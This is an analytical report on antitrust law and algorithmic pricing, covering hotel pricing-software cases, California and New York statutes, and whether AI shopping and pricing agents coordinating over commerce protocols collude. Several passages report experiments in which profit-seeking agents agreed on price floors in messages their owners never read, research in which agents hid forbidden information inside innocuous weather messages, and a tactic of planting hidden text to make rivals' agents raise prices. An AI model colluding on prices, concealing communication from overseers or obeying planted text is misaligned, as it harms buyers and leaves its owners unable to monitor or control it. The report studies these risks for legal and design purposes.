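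As in Las Vegas, the hotels could override the recommended prices but allegedly accepted 90% of them. The Atlantic City guests added that Cendyn reserved overrides for times of "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them. A former Cendyn executive had also encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". McKee wrote that such claims may fail if sellers routinely depart from the recommended prices, but a few departures don't prevent an agreement.

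### Were higher prices suspicious?

In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. McKee found this suspicious because a casino-hotel with falling occupancy would be expected to cut its room prices to attract gamblers. In 2017 gambling brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City, and rooms only 11%. The opinion says "we can think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' failure to cut prices.

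Other explanations are possible. By the guests' own figures, room revenue rose by about 19% (0.95 × 1.25 = 1.19). A hotel that had been pricing its rooms too low might have profited from raising prices, even if it lost some gamblers. US consumer prices also rose by about 14% over the same three years, which accounts for much of the 25% price increase. Hard Rock, one of the hotels in the case, showed no clear price trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

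The Las Vegas guests had similarly argued that the software shifted hotels from filling rooms to making more profit on each one. Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in a firm maximising its profit. The two judges drew opposite conclusions from much the same pattern. Choosing between them requires knowing whether a single Atlantic City hotel could have earned more by cutting its prices while the others held theirs. The case may now produce that evidence, and McKee stressed that the guests will face a heavier burden at the next stage.

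### How much the two rulings conflict

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the appeals courts that could lead to Supreme Court review. The conflict is narrower than the opposite results suggest, because the two groups of guests made different claims. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other, and they never alleged that the software pooled the hotels' data. The Atlantic City guests alleged both, and Judge Bea's opinion in the Las Vegas case had left room for such a claim.

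Bea and McKee still differ in attitude. Bea treated pricing software as one more business service, while McKee began with warnings that algorithms could let firms collude without communicating. But McKee accepted that competitors may use the same software. When a group that supported the hotels asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same formulas in Excel, McKee answered that the guests had alleged much more, including an exchange of private data and confidence that competitors wouldn't undercut the recommended price.

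Both cases concern Cendyn's products. Unless Cendyn set them up differently in the two cities, the software pooled the hotels' private data in both or in neither, but only the guests in one city alleged that it did.

### An open case in Britain and a Danish warning

Authorities outside the United States are looking at similar tools. In 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation involving hotel groups and CoStar, whose data platform hotels use to compare their performance with their competitors'. The investigation is still open, and the authority has made no findings. Hotels can use benchmarks without receiving a recommended price, so the case may show to what extent exchanging data can break the law even without price recommendations.

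In May 2026 Denmark's competition authority warned about an AI accounting assistant that benchmarked users' fees and suggested increases. A firm might install such an assistant for its accounts without realising that it would also advise both the firm and its competitors on pricing. But once the assistant has compared the firm's fees with other users' fees and suggested raising them, the firm would find it harder to argue, under *VM Remonts*, that it couldn't have foreseen collusion by its provider.

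### California's rules on common pricing algorithms

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and amended the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law. It defines a *common pricing algorithm* as a methodology, shared by at least two users, that draws on competitors' data to recommend or set a price or commercial term, or to "influence" one in some other way. Commercial terms include level of service, availability and output.

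The definition is broad. A "methodology" needn't involve AI, and "influence" covers advice that a seller is free to ignore. The statute also doesn't limit competitor data to private information. If Finch and Heron both subscribe to a tool that reads public catalogues and suggests paper prices, they are using a common pricing algorithm.

That isn't illegal in itself. The statute prohibits two things, the first of which is using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Such conspiracies were already illegal, but the statute makes explicit that the ban covers vendors that supply the algorithm as well as sellers that use it.

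The rule on coercion goes further. It prohibits anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing someone else to adopt the price or term it recommends for the same or similar products. A claimant doesn't have to prove that the sellers agreed with each other, so the rule could apply to sellers connected only through a shared hub.

However, the statute doesn't define coercion. If a vendor threatens to take the software away unless Finch charges $6 for paper, that looks like coercion. Sellers comply because of this kind of threat in Harrington and Ortner's model. An adviser who phones Finch once to ask why it rejected a price probably hasn't coerced it. Scoring sellers on their overrides, as Cendyn allegedly did, falls somewhere in between, and courts will have to decide whether it counts as coercion.

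AB 325 also makes it easier for a complaint to proceed under the Cartwright Act, whether or not the claim involves algorithms. The complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it doesn't have to include "facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". A claimant can therefore get past the first stage even if the sellers might have raised their prices independently, but must still prove the conspiracy later.

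This advantage may depend on whether a state or federal court hears the case. Federal courts generally follow their own rules on what a complaint must contain, even when they apply state law, and defendants can often move large class actions from state to federal court.

### New York's ban on coordinated rent-setting

New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only residential rents but doesn't require coercion. It applies to software or data services that perform a *coordinating function*, which means collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analysing the information by computer, and recommending rents or other lease terms.

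A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or with reckless disregard setting rents based on such recommendations. A claimant doesn't need separate proof that landlords promised each other anything. A vendor can also be liable for knowingly or recklessly facilitating an agreement among landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing such a service.

New York's law makes no exception for public data, and it covers historical prices as well as current ones. It also treats training an algorithm on the information as analysis. The law could therefore cover software that the RealPage decree permits. For example, the decree lets RealPage train its renewal model on leases that ended more than a year ago, but New York's definition has no age limit. The decree doesn't protect RealPage here, because it leaves states free to impose stricter rules on private data.

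If Finch and Heron were landlords, New York could therefore prohibit an arrangement that California would allow unless it involved a conspiracy or coercion. New York's rule is easier to enforce because a claimant doesn't have to show that the landlords had an understanding. But it may also stop them from using software that improves their forecasts without weakening competition. California's rule lets sellers keep such software, but claimants have to argue over whether there was an agreement or coercion.

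### What decided the outcomes

The three main US cases are similar in several ways, which helps to show which facts mattered:

| | RealPage | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Pooled, according to the department | No pooling alleged | Pooled, according to guests |
| Control of the price | Landlords could reject prices, but some used automatic acceptance | Hotels could reject prices, but accepted 90% | Hotels could reject prices, but accepted 90% |
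| Knowledge of rivals' use | A landlord's manager testified to it | Not enough without an agreement | Guests alleged that all hotels knew of the shared data |
| Pressure to comply | Advisers, and slower steps to reject a price | Special permission to override | Overrides for extreme circumstances only, and scores for using them |
| Result | Mostly settled | Dismissed | Goes ahead |

The alleged acceptance rate was the same in both hotel cases, so delegating the price can't explain why they ended differently. Delegation would matter more if sellers gave up the right to reject a price, which is the question Bea left open.

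A hotel's knowledge of its competitors' software use matters mainly when the hotel also shares private data. Under Bea's reasoning, a hotel does nothing wrong merely by knowing that its competitors use the same software. Under McKee's, it may have joined a common plan if it submits its private data knowing that competitors will benefit and are doing the same.

Pressure to comply strengthened the Atlantic City complaint, but McKee treated it as evidence of an agreement rather than as a separate offence. Under AB 325, pressure that amounts to coercion can be an offence in itself.

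The strongest dividing line so far is whether the software uses private data, which is also the fact outsiders are least able to check. A guest can see that room prices have risen at six hotels, but not which records the software used before recommending those prices. If other courts follow McKee, more claimants will get far enough in their cases to obtain the vendor's records and find out what data the software used.

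## Would coordination through a protocol be unlawful?

Publishing or following an agent protocol is unlikely to break competition law by itself. The legal risk grows when a service built on the protocol passes private information between sellers or chooses their prices. The risk also depends heavily on what the sellers know. The law is least settled when sellers' agents agree on prices on their own, in messages that no person reads.

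The rulings described so far dealt with films, toys, e-books, booking systems and pricing software. None concerned an agent protocol, so the answers in this table are inferences from those cases.

| Design | Hub? | Rim? | US federal law | EU law | California's AB 325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bare specification | No | No understanding about prices | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Doesn't apply |
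| B: listing that rivals can read | Only in the economic sense | Not from reading prices, though notices aimed at rivals could help prove one | Probably lawful, unless sellers use it to make proposals | Similar, with less tolerance for announcements | Probably doesn't apply to the listing itself |
| C: hosted service with pooled data | Yes, if the operator shares what it learns | Likely if each seller knows that its rivals supply data and benefit from its own | Serious risk | Probably unlawful if sellers knowingly receive each other's private prices | Applies if the service influences prices, but a claimant must show conspiracy or coercion |
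| D: shared pricing component | Yes | Depends on private data, or on a price policy that all the sellers know about | Serious risk with private data, much less without | Probably unlawful if sellers know of a common floor and keep using the component | Applies if the component uses competitor data, with the same condition |

### The specification as a technical standard

The publisher of a bare specification passes no information from one seller to another, so it isn't a hub. But the companies that write the specification have made an agreement with each other. For example, Amazon and Target are competitors, and both help decide what a UCP message looks like. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 apply to that decision.

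Courts usually weigh the benefits of a standard against the harm instead of treating it like price-fixing. Shops have no legitimate need to agree on a price, but they do need to agree on a message format for it to be useful. A standard restricts competition a little, because the companies that adopt it choose one design over others, but it can also let many more firms compete.

In the United States, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 guarantees this treatment to bodies that develop voluntary standards through an open, balanced process that includes consensus and a right of appeal. If the body notifies the Department of Justice and the FTC of its work in time, a successful claimant can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual triple damages.

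The act protects the standards body but not the companies that take part, so Amazon and Target would still face triple damages. It also may not cover every body that calls its work a standard. OpenAI and Stripe, which jointly govern the Agentic Commerce Protocol, would struggle to show a balance of interests. UCP's sixteen-seat council would have to show that companies without a seat get a fair hearing. A body the act doesn't cover loses the cap on damages, but a court would probably still weigh the benefits of its standard.

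The EU's rules come from the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, applied them to agent protocols in its opinion on the market for AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). It classed the adoption of these protocols as standardisation agreements, which the guidelines describe as generally having substantial positive effects. Under the guidelines, a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can access it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard that misses one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal. The Commission would look at its actual effects, and the members could still defend it by showing that consumers share in the gains.

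*Agentic AI* (Suarez and Berger, 2025) notes that standards for agents may also come with patents or licensing obligations. These would matter for the access condition, because a shop can't really use an open format if it has to pay a competitor for permission.

### How a standards body can lose its protection

The simplest way to fall outside the 2004 act is to talk about prices. The act doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the standard doesn't reasonably require. It also doesn't cover agreements to fix prices or divide markets.

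Members can also corrupt the standard-setting process. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal failed 394 to 390. The Supreme Court refused to shield the largest steel conduit maker from antitrust liability. It explained that courts tolerate private standard-setting because they expect expert judgment and procedures that keep out biased interests.

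In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards body liable after volunteers on one of its committees used an official letter to suggest that a company's product was unsafe. One of the volunteers worked for a rival boiler-parts maker. The society was liable because the volunteers had appeared to speak for it, even if they were acting only for themselves and the society had never approved the letter.

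Both cases were about shutting out a competitor. A specification could also help sellers collude if members of the body that writes it chose features for that purpose. Suppose UCP's council added a field for the date when a future price takes effect. A shop that takes pre-orders could use the field legitimately. But if shoppers' agents ignored it and only rivals' pricing agents read it, it would work like the airlines' first ticket dates. An authority could then argue, as the Department of Justice did against the airlines, that competitors had agreed to run a system that made coordination needlessly easy. The council's best defence would be a record showing which buyers had asked for the field and how they used it.

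### What buyers and new sellers gain

A common protocol also has benefits to weigh against its risks. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, it lowers merchants' costs, including for small firms, lets a shop sell through several assistants instead of depending on one large platform, and makes it easier for new assistants to enter the market. A French opinion from 2015 found that standards also help buyers compare products.

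Buyers may also find it easier to change assistants. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators, including the CMA. Its March 2026 paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, suggests that wider use of the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent (A2A) could reduce the risk of users getting stuck with one vendor.

How much of this buyers will get is uncertain. French online shops get less than 5% of their traffic from AI agents, although the French authority reports that the share could approach 25% by 2030. Automation can also reduce comparison shopping, since an agent that reorders the same coffee every month may never check for a cheaper one. And a protocol can't make a seller take part. Amazon has blocked agents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity. In March 2026 a US court barred Perplexity's agent from shopping in Amazon's store, though the order is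 on hold during an appeal.

These benefits would help defend the specification in court, but not shops that used it to agree on a price of $6 for paper. US courts condemn price-fixing *per se*, so the shops couldn't argue that the protocol was good for small businesses.

### Notices written for rivals

If rivals can read a listing, Finch's agent can see Heron's public price there, and Finch may match it. Under current US law, this is parallel conduct. In the EU, it is a firm adapting to what it sees in the market. The companies that run the listing would be a hub only in the economic sense.

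*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that US antitrust law can reach tacit collusion when software does the matching, because the assumptions that justify tolerating it between people don't hold for algorithms. The practical objection that a court can't order a seller to ignore a rival's price looks weaker for software, because a court can order a firm to change its pricing program, as the RealPage decree shows. But section 1 still requires an agreement, and courts have so far been unwilling to find one in matching prices alone.

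The free-text parts of a catalogue are riskier than the prices. If Heron posts a notice that paper will cost $6 from Monday "provided others do the same", the condition is of no use to shoppers. In the United States, the notice could help prove an agreement if Finch followed it. Even if Finch ignored it, the FTC could treat it as an invitation to collude, which can be an unfair method of competition under a separate statute. In 2010 the FTC settled such a case with U-Haul, whose chief executive had allegedly invited a competitor to raise truck-rental prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. Only the FTC can bring a case under that statute.

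The European Commission has also challenged public price announcements. It was concerned that 14 container shipping lines were announcing intended price increases on their websites and in the press to test whether competitors would follow. In 2016 the lines committed to treat announced prices as binding maximums and to announce them no more than 31 days before they took effect. The Commission closed the case without finding that the lines had broken the law. The same approach would suit an agent catalogue, because a future price is useful to customers if they can already hold the seller to it, but mostly informs rivals if the seller can freely withdraw it.

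A price that Heron shows only to Finch's agent would be harder to defend than a public notice, because Heron could hardly claim that a private message to a competitor was meant to inform customers.

Sellers could also address each other's software directly. In *Agentic AI*, Prompers, Ford and colleagues describe how competitors might put hidden text in material they regularly publish to make each other's agents raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. They consider this collusion if competitors do it knowingly, and think a platform involved in passing the text between them could turn it into a hub-and-spoke case. A shop that plants such text alone commits a different kind of wrong, because it manipulates a competitor's program without any agreement.

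AB 325 probably adds little here. A catalogue displays prices without using competitors' data to influence them, although "influence" is broad enough that a claimant could argue otherwise. Shops that rent the same tool to read the catalogue and suggest prices are using a common pricing algorithm, but a claimant would still have to show conspiracy or coercion.

### Pooled data and shared prices

The operator of a service that pools sellers' private data becomes a hub once it lets one seller's data reach or influence another seller. A payment gateway that keeps each shop's records separate isn't acting as a hub.

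The sellers' knowledge then becomes crucial. Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, called the rim the "hinge" of cases about shared software. In *Old Crime, New Code*, he gives the example of two competitors that feed private data on prices and capacity into the same AI model and follow its recommendations. If each understood that its data would shape the advice the other received, Glad said, the antitrust analysis would begin with that understanding and might end with it. Glad spoke before the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City hotel case, and the revival makes his reading of the law look stronger.

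Glad also suggested that an ordinary language model could be such a hub, because most AI providers train on users' inputs by default and competing users may know it. This theory seems weak for most sellers, because they can often keep their data out of training, and their data might have very little influence on the answers a competitor later gets from a model. The theory fits much better if someone builds a pricing product on a model and promises customers that competitors' figures will improve the advice.

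A hub can also pass on information without recommending a price. US courts usually weigh the effects of such an exchange. EU and UK law is stricter about current or future private prices, and a firm that keeps accepting them will find it hard to show that it ignored them. The operator is also at risk. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*, the CMA's hotel investigation covers both the hotels and CoStar, which operates the data tool. OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) warns, however, that overly strict rules can discourage useful cooperation. For example, sellers on a shared delivery service may need to pool data on stock or capacity, which is different from pooling the discounts they offer schools.

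A shared pricing component is a hub almost by definition. If it uses competitors' private data, the analysis is the same as for the pooled service, except that recommending a price strengthens the case against it. If it uses only public data, US law is much more lenient, at least under the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the Las Vegas hotels.

Sellers could still form a rim without private data. Suppose the vendor tells Finch, Heron and Wren that its component will never quote less than $6 for paper, and that all three have it. If they know this and keep using the component, they are in much the same position as the Lithuanian travel agencies that knew about the cap on discounts. An EU court would probably find a concerted practice unless they objected or priced below the floor. A US court might reach the same result through *Interstate Circuit*, since each shop would have accepted a plan that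 it knew was also meant for the others. But the claimant would probably need more evidence that each shop was relying on the others to follow the plan.

The same example shows a gap in AB 325. A component that always quotes $6 uses no competitor data, so it may fall outside the statute's definition, while a more sophisticated program that reads public catalogues falls within it. California's ordinary ban on conspiracies would still cover the shops. Hovenkamp reports that claimants are already testing the statute in a case over software that uses data from competing petrol stations to recommend fuel prices and can send new prices straight to the pumps. A pricing component that plugs into an agent's checkout could work similarly.

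Even bookkeeping software can give pricing advice. The accounting assistant in the Danish case suggested that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they were charging less than the local average, according to the law firm Bristows.

### When agents agree and their owners don't know

Now suppose Finch and Heron each run their own pricing agent, told to maximise profit. The agents message each other over A2A and agree not to sell paper for less than $6. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel had made agreements like this by the third round. Neither owner asked for the agreement or reads the messages.

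There is no hub in this case, because the agents deal with each other directly and the protocol only carries their messages. Their agreement is in writing, so it doesn't have to be inferred from parallel prices. It is harder to establish whose agreement it is. *Price algorithm cartels as a challenge to the EU's prohibition* explains that AI agents have no legal personality, so Article 101 can't apply to the agents themselves. In law, there is an agreement only if the owners made one.

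The case for holding the agents' owners responsible often starts from Hovenkamp's remark that the Sherman Act "does not specify who must do the agreeing", but the remark supports less than it seems to. Hovenkamp was explaining how a software vendor can be the hub of a cartel without selling the cartel's product. In that example, people at each firm had made a deal with the vendor. Later in the essay, Hovenkamp writes that algorithmic collusion "requires human participation as well" and that liability depends on what the people involved agreed to do. The essay leaves open whether the law could apply to agents that work out for themselves that competing on price is unprofitable, a question a reader raised in a comment.

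The rules on employees give the owners more reason to worry. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local business association. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's criminal conviction even though the manager had told the purchasing agent not to take part in the boycott. So a US company can be guilty of an antitrust offence that an employee committed against its instructions. *Hydrolevel* extended a similar idea to volunteers.

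Contract law supports the same conclusion. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two parties' programs to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed its terms. The Sherman Act bans contracts in restraint of trade as well as conspiracies. If Finch's agent can commit Finch to buying a thousand packs of paper, its promise to Heron about prices should arguably count as Finch's agreement too. This is an inference from two separate statutes, and a court could well decline to use the first to interpret the second.

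A rule that protected owners who hadn't read their agents' messages would also encourage firms not to monitor them. A firm's safest policy would be to give its agent a profit target and a message channel and never read what the agent wrote.

**The case against.** US courts look for what the Supreme Court has called "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Finch's owner made no such commitment and didn't know there was a scheme. The comparison with employees is also imperfect, because the Hilton employee knew what he was doing and the court could attribute his intent to the company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. An owner is responsible for what a tool does, but it is odd to say that two tools reached an understanding.

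Attribution could also be harsh, because in the United States an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if nobody carries it out. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol immediately undercut the price it had agreed to, but a real company in its position might already have broken the law by making the agreement.

Schwartz (2026) considers antitrust law a poor way to protect consumers from "gullible agents", because it would also threaten business conduct that benefits consumers. Schwartz instead proposes a duty of care for firms that use pricing algorithms. Under that duty, Finch would be liable for deploying an agent carelessly, and a court wouldn't have to decide whether Finch had agreed to anything.

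**What enforcers have said.** Glad said that conspirators might use AI agents to coordinate with each other's agents, and that the relevant intent would be that of the people who chose to feed such a system and depend on it. This covers an owner who sends an agent to collude. It fits much less well when the owner knew nothing about the collusion, since Glad also said that intent depends on "what you knew and what you did with what you knew".

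The European Commission's guidelines are less forgiving. They state that firms can't avoid liability by saying that an algorithm set their prices. Prompers and colleagues quote them as comparing an algorithm to an employee or a consultant working under the firm's "direction or control". Under EU law, a company is responsible for its employees' collusion even if its managers knew nothing about it. When an independent service provider colludes, *VM Remonts* makes the company liable only if it controlled the provider, knew about the collusion or could have foreseen the risk. Kjær-Hansen's *An EU perspective on the US cases* cites the guidelines and *VM Remonts* side by side, but an owner could exploit the difference between them. If an outside vendor runs the agent, updates its model and decides how it responds to other agents, Finch could argue that the agent is closer to an independent provider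 than to an employee. A judge might accept that argument, because the guidelines bind the Commission but not the courts.

The argument might not protect Finch from liability, because accepting a foreseeable risk is enough under *VM Remonts*. Several research groups have published experiments in which agents with a profit target and a message channel agreed on prices. Each new result makes it harder for a firm to claim that it couldn't have foreseen such an agreement.

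An older academic paper, whose abstract PYMNTS reproduces, notes that under EU law, unlawful collusion can result from one firm disclosing sensitive information to another, even if neither intended to restrict competition. If so, an authority might not have to show that Finch and Heron meant to fix prices. It could instead show that their agents exchanged plans and then set prices with that knowledge.

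The firmest official UK statement on responsibility for AI agents concerns consumer law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. Some law firms apply this to competition law too. Bristows does so without qualification, while a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons says only that businesses "may likewise be ultimately responsible". The cautious version is safer, since misleading a customer doesn't require an agreement with anyone. The DRCF's paper says that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility for complying with the law, including competition law, but it also says that it isn't a statement of policy.

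On this evidence, an EU or UK authority would probably attribute the agreement to the owners and fine them. A civil claim in the United States would have a reasonable chance of getting past a motion to dismiss, particularly if the complaint included the messages, but its final outcome is hard to predict. A US criminal conviction seems unlikely if no person at either firm knew.

All three predictions change once an owner finds out. If Heron's manager reads the messages and leaves the $6 floor in place, Heron has accepted the agreement in a way that courts have recognised since 1939.

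Coordination through a protocol should be easier to prove than most cartels, provided investigators can understand the messages. Glad pointed out that automated tools leave more of a trail than a conspiracy on paper, including a log of each query to a language model. But the CMA cites research in which agents told not to share information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

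### How worried are the authorities?

The French authority opened its inquiry in January 2026. Its public consultation asked about standards such as UCP and about algorithmic collusion, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition authority closes consultation on inquiry into competitive functioning*. About forty companies and organisations responded. Several saw a risk of collusion, but only if agents came to set prices for sellers and negotiate them for buyers. One online retailer worried that learning agents might align prices for long periods without anyone intending it. The authority noted that tacit coordination would be a concern if sellers used only a few different agents.

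The Autorité de la concurrence concluded that agents' role is too limited for algorithmic cartels because they can't yet negotiate or fully represent a buyer on their own. That is a reasonable description of French shopping in mid-2026, when no agent could complete a purchase there. But it is less reassuring about sellers, whose agents kept prices high in the experiments described earlier by watching each other's prices, without needing to negotiate with a buyer.

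The authority gave much more space to who controls the standards. Most respondents feared that a dominant company, or a small group that included one, would take control of a protocol and impose its terms on everyone else. Some online retailers said that whoever controls the technical standard will control the sector. Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* therefore recommends that companies develop these standards through "transparent, open and collaborative processes". Open processes would help keep a protocol within the EU's conditions for standard-setting, but they wouldn't do much to prevent collusion, because rivals can read an open catalogue too.

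International work has concentrated on who is responsible for what agents do. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) lists liability for agents' conduct among the questions that need more research. The OECD recommends asking whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's behaviour, and suggests that liability may have to depend less on intent and more on responsibility for design and oversight. That shift would resolve the case of the unread messages, but it would be a large change for US law, where the agreement is the offence. The European Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, has said that agents colluding on their own initiative require "serious reflections", according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*.

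The DRCF calls the risk of algorithmic collusion significant but notes that all the evidence it cites comes from experiments or simulations. It mentions A2A twice, once as a way to avoid depending on a single vendor and once as a way for agents to communicate faster than they could in ordinary language. The second description is a little misleading, because an A2A message can be written in plain English.

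The paper also warns that harmful behaviour may emerge from a network of agents even if no single agent looks like a problem. This would be harder for competition law to deal with than the case of Finch and Heron, whose agents made an agreement that a court could attribute to someone. If prices rose because hundreds of agents had each adjusted to the others, there might be no agreement.

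## Which design and monitoring choices make collusion harder?

Competition authorities usually act after prices have risen, and if agents have only adjusted to each other, there may be no agreement to prosecute. The companies that write a protocol or run a service on it can act earlier. They can limit what sellers send and read, and change how much a seller earns by cutting its price. Most of these measures also disadvantage honest buyers or sellers in some way.

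### What sellers can send

A protocol can leave out fields that mainly help rivals coordinate. If a catalogue has no place for a future price, and its operator rejects notices that contain one, Heron can't announce $6 paper for Monday and back out when Finch doesn't follow. It has to raise its price first and lose sales while it waits for Finch. Such a rule removes a way to signal intentions without losing sales, as the ban on first ticket dates did for the airlines. But shops that take pre-orders and suppliers of schools that budget months ahead need to quote future prices. A field only for future prices that the seller must honor would meet those needs and be much less useful for bargaining with rivals.

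Free text is harder to give up. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests restricting messages to what the task requires and limiting or filtering the rest. In a shopping catalogue, a fixed list of codes such as "ships late" or "final sale" could replace notices in the seller's own words. This would remove one way for sellers to share proposals with each other or divide customers among themselves, but Heron could no longer warn shoppers that a printer comes without a cable unless the list had a code for that.

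A specification can't enforce such limits by itself, because sellers can still email each other or use Agent2Agent, which carries any text. A marketplace operator can refuse to deliver messages between sellers' agents, but it would have to make exceptions for messages such as wholesale orders, since competing shops sometimes legitimately buy stock from each other. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents that can't write to each other may learn to coordinate through the timing or order of their actions.

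### Who can read an offer

Hiding prices from rivals would make price cuts harder to detect and would keep sellers from coordinating around posted prices. But it is difficult, because Finch's pricing agent can pose as a shopper's assistant. The operator would have to establish whom every agent works for, so agents could no longer join without permission. That could shut out new assistants and price-comparison services, which do a lot to make sellers compete.

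The effect on prices would depend on the sellers' software. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents sold identical goods in a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale, so the competitive price is roughly cost. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices well above cost. Models that received a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price. This fits the idea that rivals' price histories help sellers coordinate. But the two set-ups also differed in how often the model acted and whether it produced a price or a pricing plan, so hiding the histories may not explain the whole difference.

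Simpler learning programs started competing sooner when they could see rivals' prices. Pairs that used the rival's price to work out what they could have earned at other prices became competitive within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned by trial and error took a median of about 600,000. Hiding rivals' prices from programs like these could therefore keep prices high for longer.

Hiding rivals' prices from only some sellers is also risky. Melbourne drivers paid more for fuel after Coles lost its data on rivals' prices. When Bichler and colleagues paired a model that had access to its rival's prices with one that didn't, the first set a high price and the second learned to price just below it, so both prices could stay above cost.

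The case for secrecy is stronger for private offers. A school that wants forty printers could ask Finch, Heron and Wren for one sealed offer each and keep the losing offers to itself. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that open auctions let bidders signal to each other and punish anyone who breaks their agreement, whereas in a sealed auction a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without being spotted immediately. But the school can no longer use one seller's offer to push down another's. If it is a public school, it may also have to publish the winning price, because openness helps expose corruption even though it also helps cartels.

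### How fast and how finely to release data

In the paper market, Finch earns an extra $2,000 a week by undercutting Heron until Heron reacts. If sales are spread evenly, Finch gains about 20 cents if Heron spots the cut after a minute, $286 after a day and $6,000 after three weeks. Slower detection therefore makes cheating more tempting and a cartel harder to hold together.

Buyers' agents need current prices, so an operator can delay only information that shoppers don't use, such as the discounts other customers received. Short delays may not be enough. Three months was too short in the Danish concrete market, and the RealPage settlement requires at least twelve months for private leases. Long delays also make sellers' forecasts worse, because it is hard to judge how much paper to order this August from last year's discounts.

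Averages and totals hide individual discounts, but cartel members can still use them to check whether each has kept to its market share. An operator could release them only when many sellers contribute, so that none can work out another's figures, but sellers in small markets would then get no benchmark.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change over time, so that they can't build relationships with particular rivals. This could work while sellers are bidding for an order, but the winning seller would have to reveal its identity before the sale is complete, because the buyer needs to know who will give a refund if the product is faulty.

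### Sending customers to the seller that cuts its price

A marketplace operator can also make price cuts more profitable. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest study two ways of doing this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023) and give the details in their 2020 working paper.

Under the simpler rule, the platform shows buyers only the cheapest sellers. If the sellers are competing, this pushes prices down towards cost. If they are colluding, the rule makes cheating more attractive because a price cut brings in more customers, but patient sellers can still keep colluding. When the platform shows one seller out of two, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain the monopoly price. Buyers then get slightly lower prices but much less choice, and are worse off overall.

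The second rule also rewards a seller for past price cuts. The cheapest seller wins the display and keeps it as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set amount. This protects a seller from retaliation when it breaks away from a cartel.

Suppose customers buy 10,000 packs of paper a week at any price up to $6, and each pack costs the shops $2. At $6, Finch and Heron together make $40,000 a week, an average of $20,000 each. The platform sets a cushion of $2.50. Finch undercuts Heron by a cent, makes nearly the whole $40,000 that week and then lowers its price to $4.50. To win the display back, Heron would have to charge less than $2 and sell at a loss. Finch can therefore make $25,000 a week for as long as it likes, which is more than its $20,000 share of the cartel's profit. Heron could do the same, so neither can trust the other to hold the price at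 $6, however patient they are. In theory, competition to get the display first drives the price down to cost.

Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano's market, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Without steering, the average price was $1.68, against a competitive price of $1.47. The table shows how the rules changed prices and consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. For the second rule, it shows results for the most effective share of buyers to steer, which was 96% or 99%.

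| Products | Rule | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | Show the cheapest | Down 7% | Down 7% |
| Clearly different | Reward past cuts too | Down 18% | Up 25% |
| Close substitutes | Show the cheapest | Down 8% | Up 35% |
| Close substitutes | Reward past cuts too | Down 15% | Up 75% |

The results depended on the programs' learning settings. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of these settings in a market where products clearly differed and 70% of buyers were steered. Rewarding past price cuts helped buyers in 68% of the combinations, while the simpler rule helped them in 13%. With three sellers, the figures were 98% and 0%.

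The benefits dropped sharply when the platform steered every buyer. A hidden seller then sold nothing at a wide range of prices, so its program couldn't learn that cutting its price would help. Very large cushions caused a similar problem. Consumer surplus rose by up to 50% when programs could track which seller held the display, which is a reason for a platform to explain its rule to sellers.

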